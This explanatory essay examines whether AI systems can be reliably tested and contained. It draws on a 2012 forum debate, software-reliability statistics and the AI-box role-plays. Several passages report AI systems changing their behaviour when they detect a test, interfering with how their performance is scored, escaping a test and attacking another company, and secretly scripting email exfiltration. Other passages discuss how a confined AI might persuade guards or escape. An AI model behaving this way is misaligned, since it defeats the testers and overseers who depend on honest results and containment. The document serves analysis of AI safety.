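# Whether AI Systems Can Be Contained and Tested Reliably

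## The dispute over testing intelligent machines, and its terms

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test a new system before they release it, and they run the riskier tests in a closed-off environment so that a fault does no damage outside. AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether this practice can still work once the system is more capable than its testers. Such a system might break out of the environment, or it might recognise the test and behave well only while the test lasts. Some engineers expect tests to improve in response to each new difficulty, as they did for other machines. Others doubt that people will ever face such a system without capable machines to help them.

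### The exchange of March 2012

All of these positions appear in one short argument on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In *A Primer On Risks From AI*, posted on 24 March, forum member XiXiDu (2012) argued that people will sooner or later build a machine with general intelligence, that it will probably improve itself well past the human level, and that its goals are unlikely to match human values by accident because those values are so complex. A commenter, timtyler, disagreed, writing that New York City and the Linux operating system are complex too, yet both exist, and that engineers would build values into a machine on purpose, as they built air bags into cars. John_Maxwell replied that people had built New York and Linux incrementally, and wrote, "We can't easily test a super intelligent AI's morality in advance of deploying it." He added that getting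 a single thing wrong would mean failure.

In the thread under *A Primer On Risks From AI*, timtyler replied that testers would deal with such a machine "in much the same way as we test them today". Testers put the machine in a virtual world and examine it there. The previous generation can make a secure enough prison, an escapee has little chance of overtaking the rest of society and its technology, and one mistake is rarely fatal anyway. Forum readers voted this comment down to minus eight, and gave plus ten to wedrifid's one-line answer that the job is "a lot harder than rocket science". (Some stored copies of the thread omit the commenters' names, but the order of the comments on LessWrong itself settles who wrote what.)

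In response, timtyler said that he tested machines every day and that it did not seem that difficult. He also made a different argument, that the problem was "framed badly" because humans would not do the testing alone: "Machines get tested by humans in conjunction with machines." He expected machines to take on more and more of the work, so the testers would get smarter along with the machines they were testing. He called this man-machine symbiosis.

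John_Maxwell asked what would happen if the machine in the virtual world realised it was being tested and behaved differently than it would outside, and whether a group of monkeys could design a cage that would hold a human. timtyler replied that if testers identify the first problem, they redesign the test. timtyler thought the monkeys were a poor analogy to anything people are likely to face, since a society able to produce such a machine would already be very advanced. John_Maxwell answered, somewhat sarcastically, that timtyler was assuming testers always notice their mistakes. The two then moved from testing to the odds of the world ending, and timtyler quoted a survey that put the overall risk of human extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent and the part due to superintelligent AI at 5 per cent.

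### Terms

Several terms that the commenters used loosely need fixed meanings. The *system under test* is the machine or program whose behaviour the testers are examining, such as a lift that an inspector loads with weights. A *test harness* runs that system, feeds it inputs and records what it does. The University of Ottawa's software-engineering glossary entry *test harness* (2001) defines it as "a program that automates testing of a system"; with AI, the term also covers the procedures around the program. A simple example is the rig in a furniture factory that presses down on a chair seat thousands of times and counts the presses until something cracks.

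The tester must then judge whether the result is right, using a *test oracle*, such as the answer key to a school exam. IBM's *test oracle* (2006) divides the oracle into the medium through which testers observe the output and the technique they use to interpret it. Either can fail without the other, as when a teacher has a perfect answer key but cannot read the students' handwriting.

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. A flight simulator is similar, because a trainee pilot can crash in it without damaging a real plane. Testers hope a sandbox will achieve *containment* (or "boxing"), which means that the system under test neither affects the outside world nor tampers with the test, except as the testers allow. In an exam hall, for example, candidates hand in their phones so that they cannot contact anyone outside, and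 the invigilator keeps the mark sheet out of their reach.

*Superintelligence* means a hypothetical system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it outdoes people only at arithmetic. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular adaptation of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes the same distinction about AlphaGo, which beat the human champion at Go but had none of people's flexibility in moving between subjects. Finally, in *human-in-the-loop testing*, people help set the tests, watch the runs or judge the results. A driving test is an example, since an examiner sits in the passenger seat and judges the driver.

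### Testing as routine engineering

The argument in timtyler's first long reply has three premises, one of which he left half-stated.

1. *Intelligent machines are machines, and testers can examine them with the methods they use on other machines.* This holds if testers can run the system many times, observe what it does, and tell right results from wrong ones. Morality makes the last condition hard to meet. A test passes, according to ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, from the American board that certifies software testers, when the actual result matches the expected one, so the tester has to know what to expect. An engineer can write down beforehand when an air bag should inflate. Nobody has an agreed specification of that kind for good character. A post on the software-testing blog Satisfice complains that people cannot even define intelligence, except as doing narrow tasks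 very fast. Its target is the people who predict superintelligence, but the complaint is just as awkward for anyone who promises to test one.

2. *Testers can put the system in a virtual world where it can do no harm.* For this the sandbox must hold the particular system inside it, and the virtual world must resemble the real one closely enough for conduct in the simulation to predict conduct after release. Software testers know a mild form of the second difficulty, since they often run acceptance tests in a simulated copy of the customer's own hardware and software. A LessWrong post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, takes the idea much further and proposes AIs that believe they are humans, and have good reason to think so. That plan works only as long as the simulation contains no clue that the AI could find.

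3. *Engineers can repair the mistakes that testing misses.* Somebody has to notice the mistake, and the damage has to stay small enough to leave people able to act. Ordinary engineering has mostly met both conditions, and the thousands of past failures that timtyler mentions are fair evidence for that. They are failures of machines that did nothing to prevent their own repair, however.

4. *Therefore testing before release, with correction afterwards, can make intelligent machines about as safe as other machines.*

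Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, acknowledges the value of this approach in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Researchers test a system; if it does badly they try another way of building it, and if it does well they are "probably in good shape". He thinks research on car safety and on making AI more capable mostly works this way, and he wishes AI safety research did too. He doubts that a good result would mean as much there, because an AI might be trying to do well on the test, which a car in a crash test is not. How much a good result proves even for ordinary software is a separate question, and timtyler took the answer for granted.

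### Superintelligence as a different kind of case

John_Maxwell's comments amount to the following argument, which later writers have filled in.

1. *A superintelligence would be far more capable than the people who test it.* The definition supplies most of this. What remains open is whether anyone will build such a system, and whether the *capability gap* (the difference in ability between the system under test and its testers) would be wide in the skills that matter for escape and deception. XiXiDu thought that even a slight advantage lets one group dominate another, and cited the Mongols, Alexander and the Spanish in the Americas. John_Maxwell himself objected to that passage: technologically weaker groups have sometimes resisted quite successfully. The argument therefore needs a large gap, or some independent reason to fear a small one.

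2. *A system that capable could defeat the sandbox or the test.* Ability is only half of what this takes. The system must also have goals that escaping, or scoring well, would serve. ASTQB's glossary has an entry for the "probe effect", in which a measuring instrument disturbs what it measures, as when a program runs a little slower with a monitor attached. Testers can estimate a disturbance like that and allow for it. The worry about a superintelligence is that its behaviour would change in exactly the way that hides the fault. Karnofsky names this after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while his sport was cracking down on drugs, and who turned out to have had an elaborate operation for concealing them. Detection of tests does not have to wait for superintelligence: according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026),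 the press release for an international scientific review, some existing models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour.

3. *Success with weaker systems does not show that a method will work on a stronger one.* This is true if something relevant changes on the way up. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, puts the change at the point where an AI becomes capable of killing everyone. A method that works only on AIs too dull to see through a trick has had all its trials before that point, and it has to work after it. The supplement compares Newtonian mechanics, which predicted superbly for everything people had tried and would fail anyone sending a payload at close to the speed of light. The comparison proves that a splendid record can stop at a boundary. It cannot prove that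 methods for making AI safe stop working at this one, which would take evidence about AI systems.

4. *A single failure could be beyond repair.* John_Maxwell called the probability of failure "conjunctive", though strictly it is success that is conjunctive, since everything has to go right together. The arithmetic is severe. If a hundred independent things must each go right, and each has a 99 per cent chance, all of them go right only about 37 per cent of the time. But it runs the other way where safeguards back each other up. If harm requires three independent safeguards to fail at once, and each fails one time in ten, harm follows one time in a thousand. So the premise depends on how many of the things that could go wrong would be fatal by themselves, and on whether the backups are really independent.

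5. *Therefore testing alone cannot establish that a superintelligence is safe to release.*

This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because John_Maxwell wrote only that people cannot *easily* test such a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, states in *MIRI's Approach* that extensive testing of smarter-than-human machines is "essential, but not sufficient". MIRI also wants to understand how the system searches for solutions and why that search should turn up only satisfactory ones. A person can accept all of this and still test as much as timtyler would.

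### Humans and machines testing together

The remark about symbiosis is an argument of its own, and a better one than the appeal to everyday practice.

1. *People already test machines with the help of other machines.* This is plainly true. Any automated test harness is an instance.

2. *As the systems under test improve, so do the testers.* For the argument to go through, better machines must make for better testing, which does not follow automatically: a program may get much better at writing code without getting equally better at finding what is wrong with code. The improvement must also come early enough. And a rise in the testers' ability is insufficient if the system under test rises faster. Let T be the ability of the humans and machines who test, and S the ability of the system they are testing. The argument needs S − T to stay small, and timtyler's observation that the testers "will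 be getting smarter" establishes only that T goes up.

3. *The machines on the testers' side are honest and do not share the faults they are looking for.* He never stated this premise, but the argument fails without it. If developers build the tester and the system under test in the same way, both may have the same blind spot, a *correlated failure*. The people in the loop would have to catch it, and by hypothesis they are doing less and less of the work.

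4. *Therefore unaided humans will never have to judge a superintelligence, and the comparison with monkeys and a cage does not apply.*

If the argument succeeds, it removes the capability gap on which John_Maxwell's case depends. It does not rule out mistakes that people cannot repair, because even testers as capable as the machine miss things. To address such mistakes, timtyler said he expected society at large to advance faster than any escaped machine could, because society has more resources and more people. This is also a claim about relative speed, and he offered no evidence for it beyond the general direction of progress.

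### Holding the system, reading the test, repairing the mistake

In much of the 2012 exchange, the two commenters fail to address each other's arguments because they were answering different questions. The three questions are whether testers can contain the system, whether test results accurately predict how it will behave after release, and whether people can repair a mistake after making it.

John_Maxwell asked two questions, and the replies, though not foolish, answered neither. He asked what happens if the machine recognises the test, meaning whether the result would be true. The reply was to redesign the harness, but testers can do that only if they already know the result was false. He also asked about the monkeys' cage, meaning whether anyone could hold the machine. The reply described what an advanced society would do about a machine that was already loose.

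In practice, too, containment can succeed where testing fails, and the reverse. A computer in a locked room with no network connection may contain a system completely, yet reveal nothing about what the system would do with a connection. A laboratory with poor security may still get accurate test results from a system that does not try to escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, makes a similar distinction, with separate headings for system evaluations, secure evaluation infrastructure and assessing the risk of losing control.

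Containment and testing overlap when a system gains access to its own mark sheet, because it has then broken containment and falsified the test, even if it never leaves the building. How reliable both must be depends on whether faults can be repaired later. Linux has shipped with faults throughout its history, and its developers fix them as users report them, so its tests don't need to be perfect. If there were no second attempt with a superintelligence, its testers would need a sandbox and a test good enough to work the first time.

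## What ordinary machine testing can show

### The case for testing as usual

In another LessWrong discussion, timtyler, who favored testing intelligent machines like any other machines, suggested that testers restore the machine to its factory settings between runs, so that it would struggle to connect its actions with their results. He also granted that developers must avoid permanent setbacks. Another commenter objected that the harness must prevent the machine from doing harm while still letting it interact with the outside world, since otherwise testers would learn too little to judge whether it is friendly. timtyler thought that building the prison was the harder part.

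Many stories about dangerous AI involve a machine that follows a badly chosen goal, such as one that floods a town because its only goal was to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they need designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine who nonetheless "would give it control of the universe without testing how it works". In his view AI is like any other technology, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. This supports only part of his argument, because by his own account governments and engineers achieved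 the fall by changing rules and designs in response to statistics on accidents that had already happened.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an organisation will not let a system make important decisions until it has performed reliably where less is at stake. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so it would never get as far as running anything important. A system might also behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the system's internals, use other AI to help detect the deception, and add safeguards outside the system.

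Self-driving cars are a large part of their evidence. They took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of use on real roads could expand on the last. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A handful of companies is a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible. Each stage of use tests the system for the next, and regulators and customers punish firms that hurry. This argument is better than Pinker's because it can hold even if some engineers are foolish.

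Ordinary testing requires organisations to wait for the evidence, and some have not. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They write that AI companies currently operate with a "move fast and break things" attitude, and argue that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they also call the control of AI agents "not a solved problem", and they expect it to keep pace with the agents' abilities only if companies invest enough in it. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. In their 2025 essay, they had expected market forces to provide adequate incentives in many cases, with regulation to fill the gaps.

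### Russell's reply to Pinker

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, argues that Pinker misunderstands the culture of safety he relies on. Russell replies that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so Pinker can't use it as a reason to stop pointing them out. Advanced societies also produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Russell believes he has identified a possible failure in how engineers build AI. They give a machine a fixed objective that they cannot specify completely, and a sufficiently capable machine will do harm in pursuing it.

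In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker said that engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell called it "a pretty optimistic idea" that people could simply test a machine more powerful than the whole human race. He gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. (Russell said the fault was in multiplication, but it was in division.) If a flaw affects one calculation in ten billion, a billion random trials will miss it about nine times out of ten.

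Russell said that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, would have uncovered the Pentium error. A chip designer can write that specification because the right answer to a division is known. With an AI that acts in the world, people want the machine and the world together to develop in ways they will like, and nobody knows how to write that as a specification. Testers would have to simulate the world and all the ways a system could use it. Russell doubted that tests of such a machine could give anyone much confidence, though he did not oppose running them.

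Pinker answered that if this complexity keeps testers from exploring everything a machine might do, it also keeps the machine from foreseeing everything people might do, so the near-miraculous superintelligence of the stories is unlikely to exist. This is a fair reply to those stories, and Russell agreed that some of the powers people imagine are nonsense, but the argument is weaker against a machine that is merely very capable.

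Russell also told a story that bears on whether clever people release badly designed systems. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, told him that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing what users see so that they click as often as possible. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. This is only Russell's account of the conversation. Still, Facebook's engineers were not stupid, and their system would have passed a test of whether it increased clicks, even though that was the wrong thing to test for.

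### From unit tests to staged release

Engineers test the parts of an ordinary program as well as the finished whole. For the controller that decides when to inflate a car's air bag, they begin with *unit tests*, which check one piece of the program by itself. One piece might use a motion sensor's reading to decide whether the car is slowing down violently enough to be in a crash. An engineer feeds it readings from just above and just below the threshold and compares each answer with the one she wrote down beforehand. If an answer is wrong, she has only a few lines of code to search.

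Pieces that work alone can still fail when combined, so the engineers next run several at once in *integration tests*. For example, the sensor might report in multiples of gravity while the program is written for metres per second squared. The program would then read a crash at 30 times gravity as 30 metres per second squared, or about 3 times gravity, and would not inflate the airbag.

Next, in *simulation*, the engineers play thousands of recorded or invented events to the complete controller, including crashes, potholes and slammed doors, because they can't afford to stage them all. They also crash some real cars, partly to check the simulation's accuracy. Finally, in a *staged release*, the maker supplies the product to a few customers and watches what happens before supplying it to more. Software companies do this routinely. They might send a new version to 1 per cent of users, compare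 its crash rate with the old version's, and then either continue or withdraw it. After every change they rerun the old tests, in case the change has broken something that used to work.

It is sensible to run the easiest tests first and then release software in stages, so that few people encounter the faults those tests missed. This approach only partly suits AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Developers can write unit tests for the ordinary code around the model, such as the part that sends the email. The model consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and no engineer wrote down what any small group of them should do. Most testing of the model therefore has to use whole tasks, and when the model fails one, there is no faulty line of code to look for. Staged release is still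 useful as long as failures show up early and do limited damage.

### What a passed test leaves open

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers (the usual size in a modern computer) has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers instead test a tiny sample and reason about the rest. This can work quite well for simple programs, because inputs that follow the same route through the code tend to succeed or fail together, so a few can represent many. Nobody knows how to sort a language model's inputs into such groups, and a small change of wording can change the answer.

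Testers can also leave out a whole region of inputs without realising it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the test data included a consequence of the diagnosis the tool was supposed to make.

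Narayanan and Kapoor give two further examples. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers evidently had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. More tests of the same kind would not have helped in any of these cases, since testing a chatbot on many more short conversations, for example, reveals very little about long ones.

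Testers also need a way to decide whether a result is right, which is called a test oracle. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker published *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, about programs that have no oracle, or have one only in theory because using it would be too difficult. People write some programs because they don't know the answer, and other programs produce more output than anyone could check. Testers then have to rely on partial checks. They can write a second program to the same specification and compare results, run simple cases whose answers they know, or reject results that are plainly impossible. The last of these checks would catch a weather program that predicts 400 degrees for tomorrow, but it can't show whether a prediction of 21 degrees is correct.

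A weather forecast can be checked by waiting a day, but many of the jobs people would like to give AI have no such easy check. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, whereas reasonable lawyers disagree about how to prepare a filing. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble real professional work. If they are right, good scores will be most common on the tasks where they matter least.

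The oracle problem is worse for agents because the tester has to judge the agent's actions as well as the final result. If an agent books the correct flight but also emails a copy of the traveller's passport to the wrong address, it will still pass a test that checks only the booking.

### The rule of three

Suppose the trials are a fair sample of real use, the oracle is perfect, and the system passes every trial. How often might it still fail?

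Call the chance of failure on any one use p. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Now find the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

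p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three in statistics, 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the trials cannot show which.

By the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure still leave open a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. If people use the system ten million times a day, that could mean 30,000 failures daily. Testers need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million, which still allows up to ten failures a day.

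| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Whether 30,000 failures are tolerable depends on what the failures are. Users will be annoyed if the system suggests a closed restaurant, but if it deletes their files, its makers should not have released it.

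By the same arithmetic, a test can easily miss a real fault. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a thousand trials have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If the system is then used ten million times a day, the fault would appear about a thousand times on the first day.

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developers repair the system or retrain the model, then strictly speaking they have a new system, and the count starts again from zero. Earlier results are still some evidence about the new version, but only on the assumption that the change introduced no new faults.

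The rule also requires independent trials. Restoring the factory settings, as timtyler suggests, stops one run from influencing the next, but it doesn't help if the trials are too alike. If a tester asks a thousand slightly reworded versions of one question, the effective number of trials may be much closer to one than to a thousand.

According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two agents might each complete 90 tasks out of 100. If one fails at the same ten tasks every time, its users learn to do those by hand. If the other fails at a different ten each time, its users have to check everything. Both agents have the same accuracy, so testers can tell them apart only by running each task several times.

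### Failure rates too low to measure

Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to demonstrate such rates by testing. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a standard for software on which lives depend. At that rate, a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten. One failure is also too few for a confident estimate. The rule of three similarly requires about three billion missions without a failure, or 3.4 million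 years of running time.

Engineers probably can't show that a program meets the standard by extrapolating from how its failure rate falls as they find and repair bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs near the start and on less than 0.08 per cent after the programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. There is also little reason to believe that a trend holds so far beyond the data.

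Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but Butler and Finelli object that engineers would have to show how rarely the redundant programs fail together, which requires the testing they hoped to avoid. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every decision, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is then about one in a hundred million. Without independence, the chance could be anything up to about one in a hundred.

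They found one exception. A system that acts rarely and that testers can run quickly needs much less testing time. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion standard in about 1.3 years. AI developers can run thousands of copies of an agent in parallel, so three million trials are feasible for many uses.

The bottleneck is then the oracle, the method for deciding whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli note that because of this checking, a test often takes longer than the run itself. If a person needs one minute to judge each of three million trials, the judging takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A machine can judge much faster, but its mistakes then limit what the test can establish.

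Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Tests alone did not establish the billion-to-one figure for aircraft software, though engineers have other reasons to trust the software, such as careful design, proofs about parts of the code and years of service. Tests alone would also fail to establish similar odds against an AI catastrophe, even if the AI were entirely passive and honest.

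### Whether AI agents meet the conditions for reliable testing

Testing is reliable when the trials resemble real use, the testers can tell right results from wrong ones, the system does not behave differently because it is being tested, and people can repair the failures that testing misses. In late 2026, language-model agents meet these conditions for some jobs but not others.

Testers of an agent that files invoices for a single company can draw a random sample from last year's invoices, which should be representative, or nearly so, of next year's. By contrast, a general agent that browses the web and reads its user's email will encounter web pages that did not exist when it was tested, messages that strangers have written to mislead it, and jobs that its testers never thought of.

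The invoice agent has a good oracle too, because an accountant or a simple program can check where each invoice went. Testers of a general agent have a usable oracle for part of its work. They can run the code it writes, or look up whether it booked the right flight. It is much harder for them to check its advice, or whether it did anything it should not have done along the way.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) reports that some OpenAI agents tried to interfere with how their performance was scored. Testers can therefore no longer assume that an agent will leave the test itself alone. An invoice agent may have little occasion to interfere with its test, but if it uses the same underlying model, its testers need some reason to think it won't.

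The company can correct a misfiled invoice by moving it, but a payment or a leaked document is harder to take back. Developers may also not know what to repair. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, in which case a measure against one fault helped to cause another.

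The routine-engineering argument therefore works well for the invoice agent. Its developers can run a few thousand trials, state a failure rate, and release the agent in stages to companies that accept that rate. Developers of a general agent with access to somebody's email and bank account cannot state such a rate, because they have no fair sample of the situations it will encounter and no way to determine whether much of what it does is correct.

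## Whether a system can be contained while it is tested

If testers cannot say how often a general agent will fail, they need to run it where its failures do no damage. In LessWrong threads in 2010, timtyler argued that people already know how to build such places. He gave the example of prisons, which hold intelligent people even though some are cleverer than their guards and prisoners often outnumber guards. In his view, many weak agents can restrain a strong one, the guards can be machines, and a cage needs no intelligence at all. He also expected smarter programs to lead to smarter containment. He thought a project that gave up on testing because a superintelligence might get round it would almost inevitably lose to a rival.

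### Prisons, guards and cages

Prisons show that intelligence alone is not enough to escape, but only for the narrow range of intelligence found in humans. A clever prisoner thinks at about the same speed as a guard, has one body and gets tired. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) studies an "oracle AI", a confined AI that only answers questions. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes advantages that such a system might have over a human prisoner. It might reason a thousand times faster than a person, and its owners or the system itself could copy it and combine copies with different skills into a committee. At that speed, the system would have nearly 17 hours to plan its next reply while a guard paused for a minute.

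Jailers also have the force of society behind them, as timtyler pointed out, so an escaped prisoner has to hide from the police while finding food and somewhere to sleep. A program that has copied itself to other computers has none of these problems. If recapture is part of why prisons work, their record is weaker evidence about whether an AI system can be contained.

The builders of the first box for a superintelligence would start with decades of experience in computer security. timtyler was right about this when he replied to a commenter who had compared the box to the first prison and asked how effective that prison was. He said the box would be nothing like it. But *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) found that the closest well-studied problem was containing malware, which has significantly different requirements. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,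 is AI that can do most of what people can do.) A computer virus usually cannot invent a new attack after an analyst has isolated it, whereas a capable AI might.

Whether weak guards can hold a strong prisoner depends on how many of them must agree to open the door. Suppose there are ten guards, and the prisoner has a 5 per cent chance of persuading each one. If any guard can open the door alone, the prisoner gets out about 40 per cent of the time. If all ten must agree, and they decide independently, the chance is about one in ten trillion. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because an argument that works on one guard will probably work on others. The same is true of machine guards if their developers built them alike.

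The cage is the best of timtyler's examples. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* likewise argues that a confined AI might conceivably hack a very advanced electronic lock, but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". A simple barrier has few weaknesses for a clever prisoner to exploit. This partly answers John_Maxwell's question about whether monkeys could design a cage that would hold a human, since a man in a deep pit with smooth walls will stay there however much cleverer he is than the monkeys.

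The monkeys holding a man in a pit cannot list all the ways he might get out. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the similar example of a chimp who feels safe from humans because he has climbed a tree, and who could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The example is a good warning about barriers that only look complete. But the humans in it already have their tools, and the man in the pit does not, so whether he can escape depends partly on what he can reach.

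A software sandbox is a complicated machine, and a program running inside it can operate some of its parts. Babcock and colleagues note that people were still finding security faults in leading sandboxes and in virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. Yudkowsky, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, says that keeping events inside boundaries works much better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than one's own. This is a fair point about software barriers, but it applies much less to physical measures such as removing the network cable.

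The think tank RAND has gone further than timtyler, claiming that many existing safeguards on information might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people of ordinary intelligence have already beaten many of these safeguards. If so, nobody should expect the beaten ones to stop a superintelligence. This argument doesn't apply to safeguards that no one has beaten, so testers have to assess each one separately.

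timtyler predicted smarter boxes in a discussion of a design by Paul Christiano, who hoped to use cryptography to confine an unfriendly AI. Another commenter objected that smarter boxes "have to come from somewhere", and that Christiano was at least proposing one. timtyler replied that he was making a projection, not a plan, and that more intelligence would help the jailers and the jailed equally. Someone challenged this extrapolation by asking how long it would be until transistors became subatomic particles. Smarter programs will surely help people find holes in a sandbox, but the claim that both sides would benefit equally needs an argument, because a single usable hole is enough for the AI to escape.

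He also remarked in 2010 that thousands of people already connected their machine-learning projects to the internet without thinking about the supposed danger. He meant this to be reassuring, and at the time it was. But it also suggests that people will not bother with a smarter box until something goes wrong, as it did when OpenAI's agents got out of a test in 2026.

### The AI-box role-plays

Some of timtyler's critics answered him by citing a game. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware and could not imagine anything it might say that would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, could free the AI by deciding to, and would win a small sum by holding out for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July,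 and both let him out.

After the second game he wrote down the rules. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, but could argue badly, drop out of character or just go on refusing. The AI player could not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words did not count. There was one gatekeeper, who could not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asked for a cure for cancer and then tested it, the AI player decided what the test found.

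In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two, which brought his total to three wins in five, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Other people have repeated the game. In 2013, a forum member called Tuxedage announced two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and also rewrote Yudkowsky's rules, having found them lacking.

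Yudkowsky has published almost nothing about what happened in his games. Under the rules, neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. He wanted this secrecy to stop critics from reading the winning argument and deciding that they would have resisted it. His one hint is that he had no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". A reader, Hal Finney, suggested that gatekeepers answer questions in public beforehand, so that others could see how firmly they had made up their minds.

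The games are very weak statistical evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if the players were a random sample of possible gatekeepers, which they were not. The games do refute the claim that nobody who has firmly resolved to say no can be talked out of it by text, but they are a poor guide to what a real gatekeeper would do. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, because releasing a real AI could be disastrous. But a real AI might also be able to offer a real cure for cancer, while Yudkowsky could offer only a pretend one.

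timtyler had a different objection: "Programmers don't build their test harnesses out of human beings." In a well-designed harness, no guard sits at a terminal with the power to release the program, and the software that blocks a network connection can't be flattered. This disposes of the game as a picture of the test while it is running. It doesn't remove people altogether, because people configure the harness, read the results and decide afterwards whether to release the system.

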